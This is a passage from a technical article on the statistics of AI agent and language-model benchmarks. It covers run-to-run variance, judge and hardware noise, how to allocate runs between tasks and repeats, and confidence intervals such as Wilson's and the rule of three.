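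For an agent, this would make only the model repeatable. A test command may print how long it took, and that number becomes part of the model's next input. Bjarnason and colleagues list tool execution and timing as other possible sources of variation.

In their own results, setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and for four of them it was higher. None of the four increases is statistically significant on its own, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise.

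### Lowering the temperature changes what the score measures

Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. Even a precise measurement of its score at temperature zero would not show how it performs at the recommended setting. The other two models' scores moved by less than two percentage points, but finding that out required running them at both temperatures.

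A lower temperature can make an evaluation less informative even when the average score stays the same. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions with a single token, picking the right answer with probability 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half. Its average score is 50%, and almost all of the variance is within tasks (σ_w² is 0.24 and σ_b² is 0.01). With ten runs on each of 100 questions, the standard error for the task population is √((0.01 + 0.024)/100), or 1.8 percentage points.

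At temperature zero, assuming no rounding effects, the model gets the first half right every time and the second half wrong every time. The average is still 50% and every run gives the same results, but σ_b² has risen to 0.25 because lowering the temperature turned variation between runs into variation between tasks. The standard error is 5.0 points, and more runs cannot reduce it. It makes more sense to test a system at the temperature its users will use and to reduce the noise with more runs.

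### How many runs does a gain need?

The planning relation gives n = 15.7σ²/δ² runs per task for each agent, at 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, where σ is the standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score between runs and δ is the smallest difference between two agents' mean scores that the test should detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated n for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured.

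| True gain to detect (points) | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a one-point gain at the median takes 36 runs per task, or 18,000 runs for each agent on 500 tasks. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it takes 77 runs per task.

The table applies only to the fixed-benchmark target and assumes that the standard deviation is known. If the standard deviation is instead estimated at 1.5 points from ten runs, its 95% confidence interval implies that detecting a one-point gain could take anywhere from 17 to 118 runs per task.

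When evaluators estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs that they are comparing, those runs sometimes land close together by chance. The estimate is then far too small, and an ordinary difference looks impressive. The t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, corrects for this by raising the threshold for significance. With R runs per task for each agent, its shape depends on the number of independent deviations (degrees of freedom) in the estimate, which is 2(R − 1). The next table compares the smallest gains that a design can detect with 80% power if the true standard deviation is 1.5 points.

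| Runs per task, each agent | Threshold (standard errors) | Detectable gain, standard deviation known | Detectable gain, standard deviation estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 4.2 points | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 2.78 | 3.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |

With two runs each, an evaluator who relies on the t distribution has only a 45% chance of detecting a five-point gain, instead of the 80% or more shown in the first table. The difference is much smaller with three runs and hardly matters by ten, since detecting a two-point gain takes ten runs instead of nine. One run each gives no estimate of the standard deviation, so the entries of 1 in the first table require an estimate from another source.

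The penalty is this severe because the calculation reduces 500 results to one score per run. The task-by-task calculation that Wang recommends gives 500 degrees of freedom per agent from two runs, which brings the threshold back to about 1.96. But it also assumes that results on different tasks vary independently. If a temporary server problem makes many tasks fail together, only the whole-benchmark scores will show the extra variation.

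### How much of the noise comes from the judge?

SWE-bench uses automatic tests to check whether an agent has fixed a bug. Many other benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, and its verdicts can also change from run to run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation came from the judge, which writes new grading criteria each time it grades a task.

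That standard deviation, 5.4 points, is suspiciously large. If tasks pass or fail independently of each other, a pass rate of 69.4% on 95 tasks has a standard deviation of at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, and less if some tasks are easier than others. With 23 runs, the excess could still be due to chance, but something may also have affected many tasks in the same run.

An evaluator can measure how much of the variation comes from the judge by saving the agent's runs and having the judge grade them again. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of 258 scenarios in which agents use tools and images to help a simulated user. They repeated the whole evaluation three times for two models, and separately had the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, grade one fixed set of runs three times.

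| Model | Standard deviation, whole process repeated | Standard deviation, only the judge repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Each repetition of the whole process includes new verdicts from the judge, so its variance should be the sum of the agent's and the judge's. The agent's part includes the simulated user, which is also a language model. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the judge's variance from the total leaves 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent. For Kimi 2.6 the result is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Three repetitions are too few, because the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three scores runs from about half the estimate to more than six times as much. The measurements suggest that the judge contributes a substantial part of the noise,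 but they are too imprecise to show how much.

Changing the judge affected scores far more than repeating the grading with the same judge. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with the default judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with a large Qwen 3.5 model. Ma and colleagues also had three experts label 100 runs. The majority of experts passed 44 of them, while the default judge passed 34. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the judge, although the Qwen judge noticeably favored other Qwen models. Repeating the grading with the same judge would not have revealed any of these differences.

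### Hardware and resource limits

The computers an agent uses can shift its score in the same systematic way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its specification, even briefly, and the loosest had no cap.

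The score was six points higher without a cap than under the strictest limit, partly because fewer tasks crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Raising the limit to three times the specification cut errors to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost four points, as the extra memory let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

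Repeating the runs on one setup cannot average out such a shift. Each whole-benchmark score is the sum of the system's expected score under a reference setup, a shift due to the actual setup, and random variation between runs. Averaging R runs divides the variance of the random part by R but leaves the shift unchanged, because it is the same in every run. Suppose two teams test identical agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and one team's machines have enough extra memory to add 1.54 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, a standard test will wrongly show a significant difference between the agents 11% of the time with one run per task, 59% with nine, and 99% with 36.

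Using the same setup for both systems removes the shift only to the extent that it affects both equally, which it may not. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing standard data-science software, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected. The memory limit is therefore part of the test, and evaluators should report it with the score. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and matched.

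Some conditions that affect scores vary by chance. Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it did not measure this formally. It recommends spreading runs over several times and days. The shift in scores then differs between sessions, so averaging over more sessions reduces its effect, but adding runs within a session does not.

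Benchmark makers have started to deal with these problems. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but counts those in which the agent used up the memory.

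A benchmark can also change when nobody touches the setup, because its tasks may rely on outside software that changes after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects of this and other kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

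## Is it better to add tasks or to repeat runs?

An evaluator who can make 5,000 runs could run a system ten times on each of 500 tasks or once on each of 5,000. If the target is performance on a fixed benchmark, only repeated runs reduce the error, because adding tasks would change the target. If the target is performance across a population of tasks, one run on each of as many tasks as possible gives the estimate with the smallest variance. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mauro Birattari found this in 2004, in work on tuning the parameters of search algorithms. His result assumes that the supply of tasks is unlimited and that adding a task takes no effort beyond running the system on it.

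### Why one run per task is best

Liu and colleagues give a formula from which the result follows. Let T be the total number of runs and r_i the number of runs on task i, and let the score be the plain average over all T runs. Each run's score differs from μ by the task's deviation, p_i − μ, plus the luck of the run. The T luck terms are independent, so they add σ_w²/T to the variance of the average, no matter which tasks the runs are on. The deviation of task i enters the sum r_i times, which multiplies its variance by r_i². Therefore

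variance of the average score = σ_w²/T + σ_b² · (Σ r_i²)/T²

Only the sum of squares, Σ r_i², depends on how the evaluator spreads the runs. Each r_i is a whole number, so r_i² is at least r_i, and the sum of squares is at least T. It equals T only if no task has more than one run. The variance is then (σ_b² + σ_w²)/T, the lowest possible with T runs.

For the repair agent that averaged 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, σ_b² and σ_w² were each about 0.113. Every plan in the table uses 5,000 runs.

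| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.67 |

Some tuning tools add a new task at each step. Chiarandini's lecture slides, *Race*, describe a procedure that draws an unseen task at random, runs every remaining candidate on it and drops those that are significantly worse than the best. It repeats this until one candidate is left or the tasks run out.

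### When the tasks run out

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, not 5,000. For a limited set of tasks, Liu and colleagues prove that the best plan is to spread the runs as evenly as possible, so that no two tasks differ by more than one run. Suppose one task has a runs and another has b, and a is larger by at least two. Moving one run from the first task to the second changes the sum of squares by

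(a − 1)² + (b + 1)² − a² − b² = 2 − 2(a − b)

which is negative, so the move reduces the variance. The evaluator can keep making such moves until all the counts are within one of each other. With 1,200 runs and 500 tasks, this means three runs on 200 of the tasks and two on the other 300.

Uneven run counts do less harm if the evaluator averages the runs on each task first and then averages over tasks. Suppose half of the 500 tasks get five runs each and the other half get 15. The standard error of the plain average over all 5,000 runs rises from 1.58 points, the value with ten runs on every task, to 1.75, mainly because some tasks count three times as much as others. Giving each task equal weight lowers it to 1.60.

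### How much can repetition buy?

With a fixed number of tasks, more runs can remove only the within-task part of the variance. Dividing the variance with one run per task by the variance with unlimited runs gives the largest factor by which repetition can reduce it:

(σ_b² + σ_w²)/σ_b² = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

Repeating runs on the same tasks can reduce variance only up to a limit, which Zhou and Wen call the variance ceiling. It equals 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. If the ceiling is 1.34, unlimited reruns reduce variance as much as adding 34% more tasks with one run each. Two runs per task remove half of the within-task variance and five remove 80%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few runs.

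Zhou and Wen measured a median ceiling of 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. For the median model, repeating runs could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%, as much as adding 34 problems to their 99 would. The repair agent's ceiling is about 2, so unlimited reruns could narrow its interval by 29%, as much as adding 500 tasks would.

Zhou and Wen say two features of their experiment kept the ceiling low. They set the temperature to 0.3, while studies that sample many solutions to each problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. Their problems also tended to be either easy or hopeless for a given model, so its five runs agreed on about 80% of them. The repair agent's runs agreed on 63% of the bugs.

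Temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because the ceiling also differs between scaffolds when each model's temperature stays the same. For the six agents in the SWE-bench experiment, at the recommended temperatures, the same calculation gives ceilings of 1.2 to 1.4 in the nano-agent scaffold and 2.0 to 2.2 in R2E-Gym. These figures are rough. For the agent in the example, the share of tasks with mixed results suggests a ceiling between 1.5 and 1.8 instead of 2. Evaluators should therefore measure the ceiling for their own system instead of using one from another study.

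This limit on how much repetition can help applies to the score of a single system. Repetition helps more when two systems are compared on the same tasks, because much of the difference in difficulty between tasks cancels out.

### How many runs when new tasks cost money?

Birattari's rule treats tasks as free, but someone has to write each new task, check it and build an automatic way to grade it. Let c_p be the cost of a new task and c_g the cost of a run. N tasks with R runs each cost N(c_p + R c_g), so a budget B pays for N = B/(c_p + R c_g) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

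variance of the average score = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R)(c_p + R c_g)/B

Multiplying out the two brackets produces four terms, two of which do not contain R. The others are R σ_b² c_g, which grows with R, and σ_w² c_p/R, which shrinks. Their product is the same for every R, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of runs per task:

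R* = √(σ_w² c_p/(σ_b² c_g))

If obtaining new tasks takes no effort, R* is zero, which in practice means one run per task, as Birattari found. An existing benchmark has tasks ready to use but only a limited number of them, so it makes sense to run all of them once before repeating any.

Suppose the repair agent's developers have $30,000, a new task costs $50 and a run costs $2. The agent's two variances are almost equal, so R* is about √25, or 5.

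| Runs per task | Tasks the budget buys | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 576 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 555 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 535 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 428 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 333 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.40 |

Using three to ten runs gives a standard error within 4% of the smallest possible, so the developers do not need precise values for the costs or the variances. Using only one raises the standard error by 20%.

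On Zhou and Wen's benchmark, where σ_w²/σ_b² was about 0.28, five runs per problem would be optimal if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. If a new problem cost ten times that, using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the optimal number. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider. Zhou and Wen say repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs as much as about 3.5 runs, which is where R* reaches 1. But an evaluator can only add whole runs, and two runs per problem beat one only when σ_w² c_p is more than twice σ_b² c_g. For that, a new problem must cost more than about seven runs on their benchmark, or more than two for the repair agent.

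### The same law in software timing

Tomas Kalibera and Richard Jones used the same square-root law in 2013 to plan measurements of how fast software runs. These measurements can be repeated at more than two levels. Cuchý (2023), in *Multi-Level Repetition Benchmarking*, distinguishes compiling the program, executing it, and repeating the code of interest within one execution. He calls each of these inner repetitions an iteration. Each level can add its own variation. For example, a new build may arrange the program differently in memory, which changes the speed of every execution of that build.

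With n₃ builds, n₂ executions of each build and n₁ iterations in each execution, the average time has variance

σ₃²/n₃ + σ₂²/(n₃n₂) + σ₁²/(n₃n₂n₁)

If c₃, c₂ and c₁ are the costs of one build, one execution and one iteration, the best numbers at the two lower levels are

n₁ = √(c₂σ₁²/(c₁σ₂²)) and n₂ = √(c₃σ₂²/(c₂σ₃²))

Both are the formula for R*, with the higher level replacing tasks and the lower level replacing runs. The number of builds then depends on the precision the experimenter needs.

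Suppose a build takes 160 seconds, starting and warming up an execution takes ten, and an iteration takes a tenth of a second. The standard deviations are 1% between builds, 2% between executions and 1% between iterations. The best plan has five iterations per execution and eight executions per build. With ten builds, it gives a standard error of 0.39% in about 41 minutes. Timing 1,000 iterations in a single execution would show little variation between them, but the true standard error would be 2.2%.

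### Adding prompts and judges

A language model's score can also depend on the wording of its instructions and, if another model grades the answers, on which judge does the grading. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula to cover both. Suppose an evaluator combines N tasks with V wordings of the prompt and M judges, and makes R calls for each combination. Leaving out some of the interactions in Messing's formula, the average score has variance

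σ_task²/N + σ_prompt²/V + σ_judge²/M + σ_task×judge²/(NM) + σ_call²/(NVMR)

The fourth term covers disagreements between judges about particular tasks, and the last covers variation between repeated calls. With one prompt and one judge, adding tasks would not reduce σ_prompt² or σ_judge².

Messing estimated these terms for 141 model responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular tasks made up another 16.7%. Repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% and require nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as a single prompt and judge.

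Tasks mattered most on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, where they accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing compared two ways to use the same number of calls. One asked each question three times. The other added new questions until all 200 had been used, then added new wordings of the prompt. Repeating each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. When an evaluator has no more tasks, new wordings may reduce error more than identical reruns.

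The benefit of testing several prompt wordings depends on which wordings the evaluator counts as legitimate. In the MMLU analysis, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings, and the prompt terms accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording; including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

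When systems are compared, a judge who is equally strict with all of them lowers their scores by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. Judges introduce error when they favor particular systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this favoritism on open-ended questions from three benchmarks and a fourth, specially selected set, with nine judges scoring answers from 0 to 5. Adding judges reduces the variance from favoritism, but adding tasks does not.

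With one judge and 30 tasks from MT-Bench, the difference between two systems had to exceed 0.63 points to be statistically significant. Using all 80 tasks would lower this threshold only to 0.54. Anand calls these thresholds minimum detectable differences, but they equal 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be detected only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 0.90 points with 30 tasks or 0.77 with 80. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were below 0.54 points, with a median of 0.17.

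Those thresholds depend heavily on the judges and their instructions. Anand deliberately included three unusual judges, one of them chosen to be weak. Anand defines reliability as the share of the variance in systems' measured scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 on 30 MT-Bench tasks took 25 judges when they were as varied as all nine in the study, but only five when they were like the six current models. In a separate comparison, switching from general grading instructions to MT-Bench's own reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to three.

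When Anand's judges instead chose the better of two answers, one judge was enough. That format has its own bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders removes this advantage on average but doubles the number of calls. Even so, asking judges to compare two answers may cost less than adding more judges.

Using several judges need not cost more than using one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, rotate a panel of five so that each judge grades an equal share of the answers, and strict and lenient judges balance out. They tested the idea on MT-Bench with scores from 1 to 10. For the weakest of their five models, a small version of Qwen 2.5, the variance of a single score was 1.53 from tasks, 0.27 from runs, 0.95 from judges and 1.49 from everything else. If one randomly chosen judge grades all 80 tasks,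 the standard error is

√(0.95 + (1.53 + 0.27 + 1.49)/80) = 0.99 points

If the judges take turns, the 0.95 disappears and the standard error is 0.20 points, still with 80 judge calls. This covers only error relative to the five judges' average, so any bias they all share remains.

Zhu and colleagues also checked how often each method ranked the wrong model first, treating the full panel's ranking as correct. With five judge calls per task, this happened in 51% of repetitions with a single judge and 20% with rotating judges. When all five judges graded the same answer, the rate was 27%, higher than with rotating judges because fewer calls were left for grading new runs.

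Calling the same judge repeatedly with the same prompt can make it look more reliable than it is. When Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0 in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, the probability that two calls with the same prompt disagree fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation from rewording the judge's prompt rose from 0.011 to 0.054. An evaluator who only repeated calls at temperature 0 would have seen almost none of this variation.

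Task wording is another source of variation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmarks usually include only one phrasing of each question, and that all the questions often come from the same people or procedure. If a model does unusually well with that style, adding more tasks in the same style doesn't remove the advantage. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several phrasings of each question and treating them as a cluster, much like repeated runs on one task.

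### Should some tasks get more runs than others?

The theorem about even spreading treats all tasks alike, but a system's results vary a lot on some tasks and never change on others. Rerunning the unchanging tasks is a waste. Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling named after Jerzy Neyman for his 1934 paper on stratified samples, solves this problem.

Let σ_i be the standard deviation between runs on task i. If every task has equal weight, task i contributes σ_i²/r_i to the error, and one more run reduces that by roughly σ_i²/r_i². In the best plan, an extra run is worth the same on every task, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving one. That makes σ_i/r_i equal across tasks, so the number of runs on each task should be proportional to its standard deviation. (If a run on task i costs c_i, the number should be proportional to σ_i/√c_i.)

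If the evaluator spreads T runs evenly across the tasks, the fixed-benchmark variance is the average σ_i², divided by T. Under Neyman allocation, it is the square of the average σ_i, divided by T. For pass/fail scores, Neyman allocation often reduces the variance only slightly. If a system's chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, the average σ_i² is 0.167 and the square of the average σ_i is 0.154, so the reduction is 7%.

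Giving some tasks more runs than others would help the repair agent most if its results varied on as few tasks as its σ_w² of 0.1125 allows. It would then have a 50% chance of success on 45% of the tasks and get the same result every time on the rest. Running each of the constant tasks once and using the remaining runs on the others would lower the fixed-benchmark standard error for 5,000 runs from 0.47 to 0.33 points. The task-population standard error would fall only from 1.58 to 1.54 points, because almost all of it comes from σ_b². The gains could be larger for measures such as running time, whose standard deviation may be hundreds of times larger on some tasks than on others.

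The evaluator also has to estimate each σ_i from data, and a few runs give a poor estimate. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of five passes in a row. An evaluator who then estimates σ_i as zero stops and records a score of 100%. If the five runs disagree, the evaluator adds many more and ends up with a score near 90%. The recorded score averages about 96%, so this procedure overstates scores on easy tasks and, by the same logic, understates them on hard ones. The evaluator can avoid the bias by using the first runs only to decide how many new runs each task gets, with at least one per task, and scoring only the new runs. But discarding the first runs may lose more precision than the uneven allocation gains.

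### What single runs leave out

Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, accept that Birattari's plan gives the most accurate average but object that it gives very little information about how an algorithm behaves on any particular task. Campelo and Wanner (2020) repeat the objection.

One run per task is enough to calculate a standard error for the task population, because the spread of single-run scores across tasks includes both kinds of variance. The evaluator needs repeated runs to separate the two kinds and to calculate the variance ceiling, R* and the fixed-benchmark interval. Zhou and Wen consider this a better reason to repeat runs on their benchmark than any gain in precision, and they find two or three runs per task enough for a first estimate.

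Estimating a system's success rate on one particular task takes far more runs of that task than estimating its average over many tasks. If a repair agent passes its only run on a bug, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of fixing that bug extends from 2.5% to 100%. Five passes in ten runs narrow the interval to 19% to 81%, and 50 passes in 100 runs narrow it to 40% to 60%. So even ten runs per task, which made the population average much less precise, give only a rough estimate for any single bug. Someone who needs to know whether an agent fixes certain bugs reliably should run it many times on each of them. Campelo and Takahashi's method bases the number of runs on the accuracy needed for each task, and the number of tasks on the power needed for the overall comparison.

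## When do the usual formulas give the wrong interval?

If an agent passes its only run on a task, the formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) gives a standard error of zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. The same happens with 20 passes in 20 runs. The normal interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works only if the average roughly follows a bell curve and the estimated standard error is about right. Small or lopsided samples can break both conditions, and related tasks make the estimated standard error too small.

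### Small samples and scores near 0% or 100%

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and ran five agents once on each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The standard error is √(0.98 × 0.02/50), or 2.0 points, so the normal interval runs from 94% to 102%.

The lower end of the interval is also wrong, so cutting the interval off at 100% would not fix it. If Astra's true success rate were 90%, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and a score of 98% would be only 1.9 standard errors too high. A true rate of 90% is therefore compatible with the result, but the normal interval excludes it because the formula uses the variance at the observed score, which is very small near 100%.

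The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, checks each possible rate p against the standard error that p itself implies. It keeps every p for which

|s̄ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[s̄ + z²/(2n) ± z√(s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
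|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 490 of 500 | 96.8% to 99.2% | 96.4% to 98.9% |
| 172 of 500 | 30.2% to 38.6% | 30.4% to 38.7% |

A Bayesian interval for Astra is almost the same, 89.6% to 99.5%. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the success rate before seeing any data. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after S passes on N tasks the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For anyone who accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this interval. People often mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

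In *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these intervals by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four benchmark sizes, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives 77% with ten tasks and 50% with three. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size, and the paper recommends using either of those two.

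Wilson's interval is still an approximation. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to guarantee at least 95% coverage, but it is wider. For Astra, it runs from 89.4% to 99.9%. The t distribution helps when the standard deviation comes from a few whole-benchmark scores, but it doesn't help here because a perfect score still has an estimated standard error of zero.

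Miller recommends the normal formula for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Wang uses it above about 100. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands of tasks but give no cutoff, because the right one depends on the circumstances. The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the system's true score. For a system with a true score of 98%, the normal interval contains that score 64% of the time with 50 tasks, 87% with 100 and 93% with 500. With 50 tasks, the system has a 36% chance of a perfect score, which produces an interval of zero width. Wilson's interval contains the true score 92% of the time with 50 tasks and is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason not to use it for all pass/fail scores on independent tasks.

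More elaborate Bayesian methods need more care. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that one such method, used for paired pass/fail scores, gets worse beyond about 125 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues compute paired intervals by drawing 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weighting each by how well it fits the results. Fewer candidates fit as the data grow, which may explain this kind of decline.

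The pass/fail formula also gives the wrong standard error for scores with partial credit. If a system earns exactly half the credit on every task, its scores do not vary, yet √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) gives its largest possible value for that number of tasks. Miller found this mistake in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where it made some intervals too wide. For such scores, the standard error should come from the observed spread across tasks.

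No interval formula accounts for mistakes in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the reference solutions were wrong instead. On 50 tasks, each such mistake would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an evaluator checks whether an agent ever deletes files it should leave alone, and sees no such failure in n runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

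(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent has no failures in n runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. It takes 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. Even an agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. With exactly one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

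With no failures, Wilson's upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84), slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models step in to protect people, reports upper limits of 11.4% for behaviors that never occurred in 30 runs, compared with 10% under the rule of three. All the runs used one scenario, and according to the paper, its intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios.

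The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, and repeated runs on a few tasks break that assumption. Suppose an agent always deletes files on 10% of tasks and never on the rest. An evaluator who runs it 30 times on each of ten randomly chosen tasks has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no failures in 300 runs. The rule would then put the failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

If no run fails, 3/N is an upper bound on the average failure rate however failure rates vary across tasks, where N is the number of tasks. A task with failure rate p_i passes all R runs with probability (1 − p_i)^R, which is never more than 1 − p_i. The chance that N random tasks all pass every run is therefore at most (1 − p)^N, where p is the average failure rate over the task population. The exact bound is 26% with ten tasks and 95% with one, no matter how many times the agent runs on each task.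 The bound 3/(NR) is still correct for the average failure rate on the tested tasks themselves.

The same problem affects other pass/fail rates. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how language models reason in games. It compares Wilson intervals, which treat every trial as independent, with intervals from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of trials sharing the same conditions. For four models, the bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. For all the models combined, they were 7.6 times as wide.

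### Related tasks

Results on different tasks can be correlated too. In the physics evaluation, the model GLM 5.3 solved 26 of the 50 problems without web access and 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues attribute the gap largely to a set of linked problems on electronic structure, where the agent with web access made a sign error early on and carried it through the set. The ordinary standard error is calculated as if the resulting failures were independent.

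The σ/√n formula leaves out products of different tasks' deviations because they average zero when the tasks are independent. For tasks in the same cluster, such as questions about the same passage of text, they usually don't. The clustered standard error puts those products back. In the form Miller gives, it is

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers all pairs of different tasks in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. This is nearly the same as adding up the deviations within each cluster, squaring each cluster's total, summing the squares, dividing by n² and taking the square root. Suppose 100 tasks come in 50 pairs, the agent gets the same result on both tasks of a pair, and it passes half the pairs. Each pair's deviations add up to +1 or −1, so the squares sum to 50. The clustered standard error is √(50/100²),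 or 7.1 points, exactly what 50 independent tasks would give. The ordinary formula gives 5.0.

Miller measured both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has each math problem in ten languages. The last column is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

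| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary (points) | Clustered (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
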